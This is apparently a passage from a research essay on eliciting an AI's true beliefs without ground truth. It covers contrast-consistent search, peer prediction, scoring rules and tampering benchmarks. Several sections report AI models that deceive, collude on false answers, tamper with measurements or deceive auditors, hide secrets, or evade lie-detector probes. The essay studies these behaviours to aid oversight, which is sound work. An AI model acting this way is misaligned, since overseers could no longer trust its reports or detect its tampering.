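More consistency rules would probably get rid of the bananas, because "banana" and "shed" don't combine under "and" and "or" as truth values do. Alice is a harder problem, because a reasonable person's beliefs obey the laws of logic and probability about as well as the truth does. Farquhar and colleagues expect that language models contain many such sets of beliefs, for different political groups, cultures and famous people, so one could not simply list them and pick out the model's own. (They are careful to add that their probes may not have found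 Alice's beliefs at all. A probe could do as well by detecting whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the text match.)

### Three harder tests

All this concerns one method, and another, Internal Coherence Maximization, does much better on standard tasks. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) suspected that standard tasks are too easy, because in most of them truth is the most prominent feature, about half of the examples are true, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lack these properties and tested several methods on the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, a model family from 2024.

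Some of the methods were probes, including Contrast-Consistent Search. Another probe was trained with correct labels on an easy task, deciding which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it would carry over to harder tasks. Bootstrapping, which takes less compute, was used instead of Internal Coherence Maximization. In bootstrapping, the model labels examples, then labels them again with its own labels in the prompt. Earlier work had found that the two procedures give labels of similar accuracy.

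**Prominent features other than truth.** The 8-billion-parameter model had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. In one version, the prompt mentioned a professor's answer, which matched one of the solutions at random, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy changed by less than 5 points for most methods when one solution had extra punctuation, and by less than 2 when one solution was written in the past or future tense.

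Another dataset contained statements by politicians and others, each with a rating for accuracy and an independent one for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels matched the political ratings better than the accuracy ratings. When it asked whether the statement was correct, almost every method's labels still matched the political ratings better. In a set of comments from news sites, every method except bootstrapping picked out toxic comments even when the prompt asked about sexually explicit ones.

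The owner of a vault will have many recordings of quiet nights and few or none of successful thefts. Canavan and colleagues imitated this imbalance with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. They scored each method on how well it ranked safe sequences above malicious ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, only the probe trained on numbers, which does not use those examples, scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Contrast-Consistent Search had scored 0.75 with the smaller model when the training set was balanced.

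On the mathematics problems, Contrast-Consistent Search did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct than when the set was balanced. One would expect this, because if all the "yes" texts are true and all the "no" texts are false, subtracting the average of each group should also remove the difference between true and false. The same should happen when every solution is wrong, but the method then did as well as with a balanced set, or better, and nobody seems to know why.

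**Questions without an answer.** The last dataset mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect. Ideally, a method would give the mathematics very high or very low scores and the opinions middling ones. The experiment measured this by the share of the variation in scores that came from within the mathematics. The share is 50% if the scores for both are equally spread out, and approaches 100% if the opinions all get about the same middling score. With the 70-billion-parameter model, some methods ranked right solutions above wrong ones more than 80% of the time, yet none had a share above 60%, which means their scores for opinions were nearly as extreme as their scores for mathematics.

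Canavan and colleagues tried combining up to 256 probes, in case truth was not the most prominent feature. They also tried adding the labelled number comparisons, either during training or to set each probe's weight. Both changes helped in some cases. Certain combinations of probes were the only methods whose labels followed accuracy more than political leaning when the prompt asked for accuracy. But neither change was reliable across the three challenges. Adding labels also makes the method depend on a person checking the easy cases, and the owner must again hope that the reporter will treat the hard cases the same way.

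The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models are old and weak by current standards, and the methods had to produce their judgments without any written reasoning. Truth might be more prominent in stronger models, but those models might also represent people's beliefs better. For the owner, it matters more that the experimenters could see the failures only because they had kept the right answers for a test set. If a method labelled her scenes by what an observer would think, she would get a complete and coherent set of labels, with no sign that anything was wrong.

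### What an inconsistency proves

Consistency looks more useful for catching errors. If the reporter's answers include both "the diamond is in the vault" and "the vault is empty", the owner can tell without visiting that at least one is false.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) sets out rules that one can apply to probability forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. The forecasts for an event and its negation must sum to one. Two wordings of the same question must get the same forecast. If P implies Q, then Q must be at least as probable as P. The forecasts for P and for Q must have the same sum as those for "P or Q" and "P and Q". Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that someone will try to rob the vault this month, a 50% chance that the alarm will ring, a 90% chance of at least one of these and a 40% chance of both. The first two numbers sum to 110% and the last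 two to 130%, so they can't all be right.

The owner can ask each question in a fresh session, so that the model has no record of its other answers. This resembles rewinding a prover in Schnorr's protocol, where two acceptable replies are enough to compute the secret. But two consistent answers from the model show only that the check found no contradiction.

We can also calculate how much avoidable error a contradiction reveals. Suppose a model gives probability 0.7 to an event and 0.5 to its negation, and the penalty for each forecast is the square of its distance from the outcome (1 if the statement turns out true, 0 if not). The model's total penalty is 0.34 if the event happens and 0.74 if it doesn't. Lowering both forecasts by 0.1, to 0.6 and 0.4, would reduce these totals to 0.32 and 0.72, an improvement of 0.02 whether or not the event happens. In general, if the two forecasts sum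 to 1 + v, the avoidable penalty is v²/2.

This proves an error without ground truth, but 0.02 is a small part of 0.34 or 0.74. A model that gives 0.99 to an event that never happens, and 0.01 to its negation, breaks no rule and gets a penalty of 1.96. A program that prints 0.5 for every question also satisfies all four rules. The benchmark also checks conditional probabilities, which would catch that program, because if P has probability 0.5, and Q has probability 0.5 given P, then "P and Q" should get 0.25. These checks wouldn't catch a program that derives every forecast from one coherent but mistaken picture of the world.

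A contradiction does not always mean that the model lacks the knowledge. Llama-3's three answers about platypuses were inconsistent, but two of them were true, and a rule that rejected all three would discard those two. If a predictor's own representations are inconsistent in this way, the direct translator will reproduce the inconsistency and fail the check, while a reporter that changes its answers to make them consistent will pass. An owner who finds a contradiction has good reason to investigate, but she still has to find out which answer is false.

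## Agreement between independent informants as a substitute

One way to find out which answer is false is to ask somebody else. One witness could make up a consistent story, but if two witnesses who have never met describe the same robbery, the most likely explanation is often that it happened. Peer prediction uses this idea to score informants. An informant scores higher the better its answer helps predict another informant's answer, so nobody needs to know the right answer to compute the score.

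### The dissatisfied buyer

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) develops the method for websites such as eBay, where buyers rate their purchases and nobody can verify their experiences. In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers of a good product are satisfied 85% of the time, and buyers of a bad one 45% of the time. A dissatisfied buyer should conclude that the product is probably bad, but the chance that the next buyer will be satisfied is still 54%. If the website paid her for agreeing with the next buyer, she could therefore expect to earn more by falsely reporting that she was satisfied.

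The website therefore uses her rating to forecast the next one, and pays her for the forecast's accuracy. The forecast gives the next buyer a 54% chance of being satisfied if she reports that she was dissatisfied, and 71% if she reports that she was satisfied. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next buyer's actual rating. If she was dissatisfied, her score averages −0.69 when she reports honestly and −0.75 when she lies. Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying while the others are honest.

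But buyers can score higher in another equilibrium. If they all always report that they were satisfied, each scores log 0.71, or −0.34, while honest buyers average −0.63. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an online experiment in which respondents quickly coordinated on false reports that paid more, and people with no incentive to be truthful were more honest.

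The website must also have all these probabilities in advance. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoids this by asking respondents both for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than respondents predicted. Suppose everyone predicts that 10% will say the diamond is gone, and 30% do. Each of those 30% gets log(30/10), about 1.1, for their answer, while everyone else gets log(70/90), about −0.25. With enough respondents, honesty maximises the expected score even for someone who believes she is in the minority.

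### A source, a target and an expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models, using a mechanism adapted from Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. In each round, one participant is the source and another is the target. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after reading the source's answer. The source's score is

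log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is log(0.8/0.5), about 0.47. If it lowers the probability to 0.2, the score is −0.92. The participants take turns in the two roles, and each one's final score is the average of its scores as a source.

The answers can be several hundred words long. The expert first reads three earlier questions with answers from both participants, called Alice and Bob in the prompt, and then the new question with Alice's answer. A program computes the probability that the expert would continue with Bob's actual answer, then repeats the calculation with Alice's answers removed. Both probabilities are tiny, but this doesn't matter because the method uses only their ratio.

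### When honesty pays

Theorem 1 assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they start with the same probabilities for every combination of answers the participants might privately hold. Experts also earn a score for accurate probabilities. Under these conditions, everyone being honest is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff.

Suppose that half of the diamonds in a large set of vaults are gone, and that two reporters are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree 82% of the time. An expert who expects this gives a probability of 0.82 to the target agreeing with the source, so agreement scores 0.49 and disagreement scores −1.02. Honest reporters average 0.22. A reporter that reverses its answers while the other stays honest averages −0.75. If both always answer "safe" and the expert expects this, the expert can predict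 the target's answer without the source, so both reporters score zero. This scoring therefore removes the better-paid equilibrium of the eBay example.

The proof rests on mutual information, a measure of how much one answer reveals about another. When everyone is honest, a source's expected score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, and distorting an answer can never increase this. (The theorem promises experts the highest payoff too, but the proof covers only participants. In the example, experts would earn most if everyone always answered "safe", because they could then predict perfectly.)

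Theorem 2 allows priors to differ, as long as participants and experts draw them independently from the same population. With enough of both, honesty is approximately an equilibrium: with probability 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε by departing from it alone. The theorem asks for at least

16·(I₀ + L₀)/ε · log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

participants and as many experts. Here |A| is the number of possible answers, I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's, and L₀ limits how far two priors can disagree about an answer. The idea is that a lie tailored to one listener's beliefs works less well on a crowd. But for a yes-or-no question with I₀ = L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the crowd must include about 1,300 participants and 1,300 experts. The theorem also doesn't show that honesty pays better than other equilibria.

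### Small experts and large participants

The experiments used far fewer models, usually one expert and a few participants. The models ranged from 135 million to 405 billion parameters, and the 37,079 questions came from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. Qiu and colleagues had the right answers but did not use them in the scoring.

The training experiment started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To produce a reward, four copies of Llama answered questions, one of them instructed to deceive, and an expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. Training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. The usual alternative, in which a language model judges each answer, recovered less, even with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

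The methods also differed greatly in how well their scores separated honest participants from deceptive ones. The judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and worked well with participants more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a capable expert gains little from the source because it can work out most answers itself, while a weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest source helps it a lot and a deceptive one harms it a lot.

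Telling which answers were correct proved harder. Scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, but scores from a 7-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of −0.16, so its wrong answers tended to score higher. Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations are always low when one variable is simply right or wrong, but this doesn't explain why the second one is negative. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by trying several on tasks with known answers, though the choice may not carry over to other questions.

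### Errors that everyone shares

In both theorems, a participant is honest if it reports its private answer, whether or not that answer is true. If the glass copy fools every participant, their honest answers are all false but still predict one another very well.

Qiu and colleagues have a partial reply. A well-informed source can help the expert predict a less informed target, including its mistakes, just as someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. Suppose the source notices the copy, but the target is fooled and answers "safe". If the source answers only "gone", the expert may lower the probability of "safe" from 0.5 to 0.2, for a score of −0.92. If the source adds that the copy would fool most observers, the expert may raise the probability to 0.8, for a score of 0.47. But a source that was fooled could also score 0.47 by answering "safe", and the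 owner couldn't tell from the scores which source was right.

Participants may also score higher by replacing their private answers with something they can all see. Theorem 1 covers participants that distort their private answers, but not this case. Suppose the two reporters from the earlier example instead report what a person would conclude from the video, which shows the diamond missing on half of the nights, though not always the nights when it is actually missing. They now agree every time. An expert who expects this raises the probability from 0.5 to 1, so the score is log 2, or 0.69. Two human simulators would therefore score about three times as high as two honest reporters. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) show in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this problem is unavoidable in peer prediction whenever informants can coordinate on signals that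 take little effort to observe, such as a picture of the item they should be evaluating.

The argument about the two vaults also applies to any number of models that all read the same file. The owner needs informants whose information about the diamond comes from different sources, such as a guard who looked at it and a scale the AI cannot reach.

### How independent are language models?

Sometimes the file does contain evidence of tampering, and then several models might be better than one, provided they don't all misread it in the same way. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the usual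 formula, n judges with average correlation ρ carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so these three carried about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

Choosing models from different developers doesn't seem to help much. In the same study, errors were about as correlated across developers as among three Gemini models, and *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found no benefit from an auditor from another model family. Similar training text is an obvious possible cause, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) points out that features of the questions could also produce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues did find a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of much weaker ones. The owner could combine leading and weaker models, though the weaker ones would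 probably miss sophisticated tampering.

Agreement can still be good evidence on some kinds of question. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models was unanimous and actually wrong on only 4 of 198 science questions. In those cases the models had all made the same assumption, for example about how to report an enthalpy, so no check based on agreement could have caught the error.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether their method merely rewards similarity to an honest majority. They mixed Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and weak experts still did well. This is good evidence that the scores measure more than similarity. But the deceptive models had been told to lie or trained to mislead, so the experiment doesn't test for errors that all the honest models share.

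### Informants who agree to lie

If both reporters in the example swap "safe" and "gone", they still agree 82% of the time and still average 0.22. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that no mechanism can reward honest reporting more than every such relabelling unless it has some information about the prior. Without that information, it cannot distinguish reporters who swap the labels in a world where 70% of diamonds are safe from honest reporters in a world where 70% are gone. Contrast-Consistent Search has the same problem with reversed answers.

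Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling unnatural and risky, and note that it takes as much effort as answering honestly. A few questions with known answers would also expose models that reversed all their answers, but not models that reversed only the answers people can't check.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward, treating 64 answers from one model as the respondents. For one small model, the share of answers that changed under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%, but three of the four other models they tried improved little or not at all on this test. They argue that a model that starts out mostly honest is unlikely to end up reversing its answers, because every mixture of honesty and reversal earns less than honesty does. Their argument wouldn't cover a reporter that starts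 out as a human simulator.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion, but they did test different numbers of deceptive models among four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed with three. But each deceptive model generated its own false answers. Models coordinated on one story would predict one another better and might be harder to catch.

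Gao and colleagues propose a simpler scheme for cases where a trusted evaluator can check a few answers. The scheme pays informants for matching the evaluator on those answers and pays them unconditionally for the rest. They show that it gives stronger incentives to be truthful than a large class of peer-prediction methods, and needs fewer checks.

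## Ground truth that arrives later or is held by the experimenter

The scheme that Gao and colleagues propose needs a trusted evaluator who can check at least a few answers. Some questions can be answered without one. Tomorrow's weather will show whether today's forecast was right, and an experimenter who trained a model to keep a secret already knows the secret. In both cases, researchers can count the model's mistakes. The vault owner has neither source of answers about whether her diamond is still there tonight, so a model's good record on other questions helps her only if it carries over to this one.

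### Rewarding honest probabilities

If a model gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty only by reporting the probability she believes.

The best-known rule of this kind is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose you believe that the chance of rain is 70%. If you report 0.7, your penalty will be 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, so on average you should expect

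0.7·0.09 + 0.3·0.49 = 0.21.

Reporting 0.5 would cost you 0.25 for certain, and reporting 1 would cost 0.30 on average. In general, if you believe q and report p, your expected penalty is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Your report p doesn't affect q(1 − q), which depends only on how uncertain you are, and (p − q)² is zero only if you report q.

Other sensible-looking penalties don't have this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, an honest report of 0.7 would give an average penalty of 0.42, while a report of 1 would give only 0.30, so you would do best to exaggerate.

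The peer-prediction schemes use the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is also a strictly proper score. It has no lower limit, so programmers usually cap it. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes training for forecasting agents, points out that the capped version is no longer exactly proper. If a program treats every forecast below 0.001 as 0.001, someone who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 gets the same score by reporting zero.

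### Training on events that have resolved

A proper scoring rule can serve as a training reward once the outcomes are known. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket and 100,000 that a program had generated. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date and gave a probability, and it received a higher reward for a lower Brier score. On 1,265 later questions, a combination of seven of its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190. The model had scored 0.215 before training, and OpenAI's o1, which was probably far larger, scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices did much better, at 0.151.

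A strictly proper reward can still make a model overconfident if the training algorithm distorts it. The standard algorithm samples several forecasts for each question and divides their rewards by the spread within that group. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model samples the forecasts 0.9 and 1. If the event happens, 1 is better by 0.01, and if it doesn't, 0.9 is better by 0.19, so on average 0.9 wins. The division makes both differences the same size, so the forecast of 1, which is better nine times in ten, now wins on average, and training pushes the model towards certainty. Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the standard algorithm, compared with 7.9% when they left out the division.

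The same company then trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with a logarithmic reward (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026, *Future-as-Label*). It used 5,120 forecasts dated between July 2024 and January 2025 for training and later ones for testing. On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.247, barely better than answering 50% every time, to 0.179. A model seven times its size scored 0.211 without this training.

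The choice of proper scoring rule may not matter much. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), models trained with Brier, logarithmic, spherical and other proper rewards all had lower Brier scores than the base model on 965 held-out questions, and their probabilities matched the actual frequencies better. But when a model has to name something, such as the winner of a prize, and its confidence is low, a Brier reward gives it little incentive to look for the right name. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) therefore adds a reward for correct answers. With it, an 8-billion-parameter model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time and made low-confidence guesses on hard questions, which improved both its accuracy and its Brier score.

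### Leaked answers and missing questions

Waiting for events takes months, so most researchers use questions that have already resolved and try to keep the answers from the model. This is called backtesting, and it can go wrong even if the model has never seen the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that is asked this in 2025 and told that the answer is known can deduce that it is "no".

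More often the selection favours "yes". Suppose 100 questions each ask whether some event will happen before 2036, and ten of the events happen in the first year. A researcher who then collects the resolved questions gets ten, all with the answer "yes", because none can resolve to "no" before 2036. A program that always prints "yes" would get a perfect score. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be inferred from the fact that the questions had resolved early. Turtel and Franklin's team avoided this by testing only on questions due to close before they built the dataset.

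Search engines can also leak information about later events. When Paleka's team searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous in the pandemic. The pages may well have been old, but the search engine ranked them using later data. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't reliably prevent leaks either, because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge predates the cutoff, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026).

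The usual test for leaks is to compare a model's scores on events from before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this test doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, so none could have memorised an answer. Four still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, which an auditor would normally take as a sign of leakage. They did better because training data is more informative about the months just after it ends than about later ones.

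They also prove that no amount of such data would show how well the model would score without leaks. Suppose its average Brier score is 0.10 on questions that resolved before its training data ended. The recorded forecasts and outcomes are equally consistent with a leak-free score of 0.10, 0.20 or, in principle, anything up to 1. Even a faint memory of the outcome can change the score a lot. If the model would have forecast 0.4 without a leak and the event happened, the penalty would have been 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, cuts the penalty by three quarters, to 0.09, while full memorisation would cut it to zero.

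Measuring a leak requires information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden change in scores at the exact date when the training data end, since scores should decline gradually if there is no leak. They also suggest comparing the model with a similar one that can't have seen the answers. Another solution is to ask only about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that does this every day and trains a model on each outcome when it arrives. After eight days of training, the model's accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions had generally improved.

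Live contests avoid leaks in the same way, and they show how good the models have become. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the spring of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead fell to 1.25 points a year later and to 0.26 points in the summer of 2026, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on another benchmark, ForecastBench, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

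A leaderboard can encourage gambling even if it uses a proper scoring rule, because the rule rewards honesty on average but the leaderboard rewards coming first. Suppose every question in a contest depends on one election that either side is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster gives 50% to everything and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who bets everything on one side gets an average score of 0.5, which is worse, but has an even chance of a perfect score of 0. A forecaster who knows nothing can also pass certain calibration tests by using much more sophisticated methods.

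### Questions that never resolve

All of this requires the answer to come out eventually, and for some questions it never does. Nobody can rerun the night to find out whether the guards would have caught the thief if the alarm had rung a minute earlier. Later evidence may also never settle whether the camera went dark because of damp or because the AI cut its power, if both would have left the same traces.

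Forecasts of what the camera will show tomorrow can be checked, and the SmartVault's predictor learned from forecasts of this kind. But if the AI puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the correct forecast is that the camera will show a diamond. A perfect Brier score on such questions therefore shows only that the predictor is good at predicting the camera, and the owner already knew that.

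She could ask a related question that does resolve, such as "Will an inspector report next month that the diamond is genuine?" A proper scoring rule will reward an honest forecast of the inspector's report. If the AI has made a fake that will fool the inspector, the honest answer is "almost certainly yes". The rule works correctly, but it elicits the AI's belief about the report when she wanted its belief about the diamond.

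Some deceptions come to light over time. A buyer may cut into the fake years later, and the owner can then label the old recordings correctly. But she would get labels only for the fakes that someone eventually discovered, and a reporter trained on them might learn to report only the kinds of tampering that get discovered. The question sets for language models have a mild form of this problem. Turtel and colleagues (2026) had another language model decide from later news what had happened, and they discarded every case it couldn't resolve with high confidence. That is reasonable for elections and court rulings, but for thefts it would discard the ones that left no clear trace.

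### Secrets planted by the experimenter

An experimenter doesn't have to wait for the truth if she sets it up herself. To test their methods for measuring leaks, Zhang and Stadie made pairs of twin models and planted leaked answers in one model of each pair. Researchers have used the same idea to test methods for extracting a model's knowledge.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), the researchers trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, a model asked about 25 + 31 should accept 56 for Alice and 66 for Bob, because Bob always adds one to the first digit. The researchers made 96 such models from eight base models and twelve sets of questions.

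They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's examples and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored each probe by the chance that it rates a true statement above a false one. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on the right answers, in Alice's prompts, scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy examples scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, about three quarters of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. So the models still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones, and a probe could find the right answers without any examples from Bob.

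In Alice's prompts, the true answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either. When the name changed to Bob, probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the output. Mallen and colleagues picked the layer using a rule that needs only Alice's examples, but they proposed the rule partly because they had seen which layers worked on Bob's.

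Models can also hold knowledge that nobody trained them to hide. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) pair each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one. They measure how well a model knows the fact by the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. Two correct ways to write an author's name and three wrong names make six pairs, so for a model that ranks five of them correctly, the fraction is 5/6. The scores can be external, such as the probability that the model would write the answer, or internal, from a probe that reads the model's internal values. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score ranks the answers clearly better than every external one.

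Gekhman and colleagues tested three small models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The internal score was higher by 40% on average, but the gap varied from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. This fits the cryptographic idea that a machine can know something it never prints. The evidence is a little weaker than the definition requires, because they tried three external scores and nobody can try them all. They had also trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions about the same four relations, all with known answers.

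Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of secret information, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. A second language model then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. Many of these improved its guesses, and the best ones relied on the trained model's text rather than its internal values.

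*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police method in which the suspect sees the true detail of a crime among invented ones, and investigators look for a sign of recognition. In eight models told to hide their answers, a probe picked out the right option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The rate was much closer to guessing when the model didn't know the answer or another procedure had removed the knowledge. The method can therefore help distinguish a model that won't answer from one that can't. But Dingeto warns that training a model to disguise its recognition can defeat the probe.

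These experiments test the extraction method rather than any answer an owner would need, but that can still be very useful. Suppose a method makes no mistakes on 300 questions drawn at random from a large collection. If its error rate on the collection were 1% or more, the chance of this would be at most 0.99^300, or about 5%. So we can be fairly confident in its answer to the next question from the same collection, even before anyone checks it. But this confidence doesn't extend to questions that nobody can check, because the collection didn't include any.

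### Does honesty carry over?

Optimists think that a reporter trained to be honest on questions with an answer key will also be honest on the rest. Even Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight. The predictor has to work out what is happening in the vault to forecast the video, so the most natural way for a reporter to answer questions may be to translate what the predictor has already worked out, since simulating a person would take extra work. Harris and colleagues add that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first. They also cite experiments in which strong models, trained on labels from weaker ones, corrected some of the weaker models' mistakes.

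Pessimists reply that the human simulator would score just as well in training. In the experiments with weak and strong models, the strong models also copied some mistakes. Harris's team suggests that models are most likely to copy systematic errors, because one simple rule can account for many of them.

Both sides agree that the scores tie, but they disagree about what training produces in that case, which is an empirical question. The quirky models give the optimists some support, since most probes followed the truth when they could just as well have followed the output. But those models had learned the right answers first and Bob's mistakes later, in a short extra round of training. A model trained from the start to output what people believe might not keep the truth in such an accessible place. The results of Canavan and colleagues also leave the question open, because their probe, trained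 on number comparisons, carried over to some harder tasks but not others.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest experimental version of the vault. In one of its four datasets, the vault is a list in a short Python program, and the diamond is an object in the list. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and three measurements follow: how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest one is, and whether a printed description of the vault contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness remains, so the hardness measurement still indicates a diamond. The other two measurements do too, because the protector has rewritten their code to always give that result.

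The training data included 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In a tenth of the untrusted programs, all three measurements were positive but the diamond was gone. The researchers trained a small language model to predict the measurements. The task was to turn this model into a detector that ranks cases where the diamond is present above cases where the measurements are falsely positive, without any correct labels for the untrusted programs. The owner faces the same task, but the researchers had the correct labels and could use them to grade the detector.

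The most obvious approach is to train on the trusted cases and hope the result generalizes to the rest. On the diamond programs, four techniques did better than simple approaches of this kind, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a detector trained on the correct labels. Another dataset has stories in which an AI must make a profit and may plan to deceive the auditors. Probes trained on the trusted stories worked on all of them, but on the other stories they ranked fake profits above real ones more often than not.

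A better technique for the stories and one other dataset was to learn from failed tampering. If the description of the vault contains "Diamond" but nothing in it is hard enough, something is probably wrong, which one can see without knowing where the diamond is. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to tell such cases from ones whose measurements agreed and were trustworthy, then used it to look for tampering where all the measurements were positive. The owner could do the same with nights when the camera shows a diamond and the scale reads zero. The technique would work less well against an AI whose tampering rarely fails, or whose failed attempts work differently from its successful ones.

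In the last dataset, the measurements are tests of computer programs. For instance, a function that should add two numbers may instead double the first one and still pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. None of the techniques came close to a detector trained on the right answers, and simple training did better than most of the cleverer methods. The models had trouble predicting the test results at all, so the techniques' poor performance may reflect the models' ability more than their honesty. The main results on all four datasets come from small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, and the researchers wrote most of the tampering themselves or had GPT-4 write it. They also used the correct labels to choose which techniques to feature in the main text, which an owner without labels couldn't have done.

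In evaluation-conditioned training, Harris and colleagues tell the model about its evaluator to influence what it carries over from training. In one experiment, they trained a model on articles with labels such as "strong progressive" or "moderate conservative", then asked it for "unbiased" articles, a label it had never seen in training. It treated opposing political views evenly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. Randomly shuffling the labels reduced this to 49.4%, so their meaning mattered. But the original model had scored 82.0% before it saw any biased articles, so the method recovered only about half of the loss.

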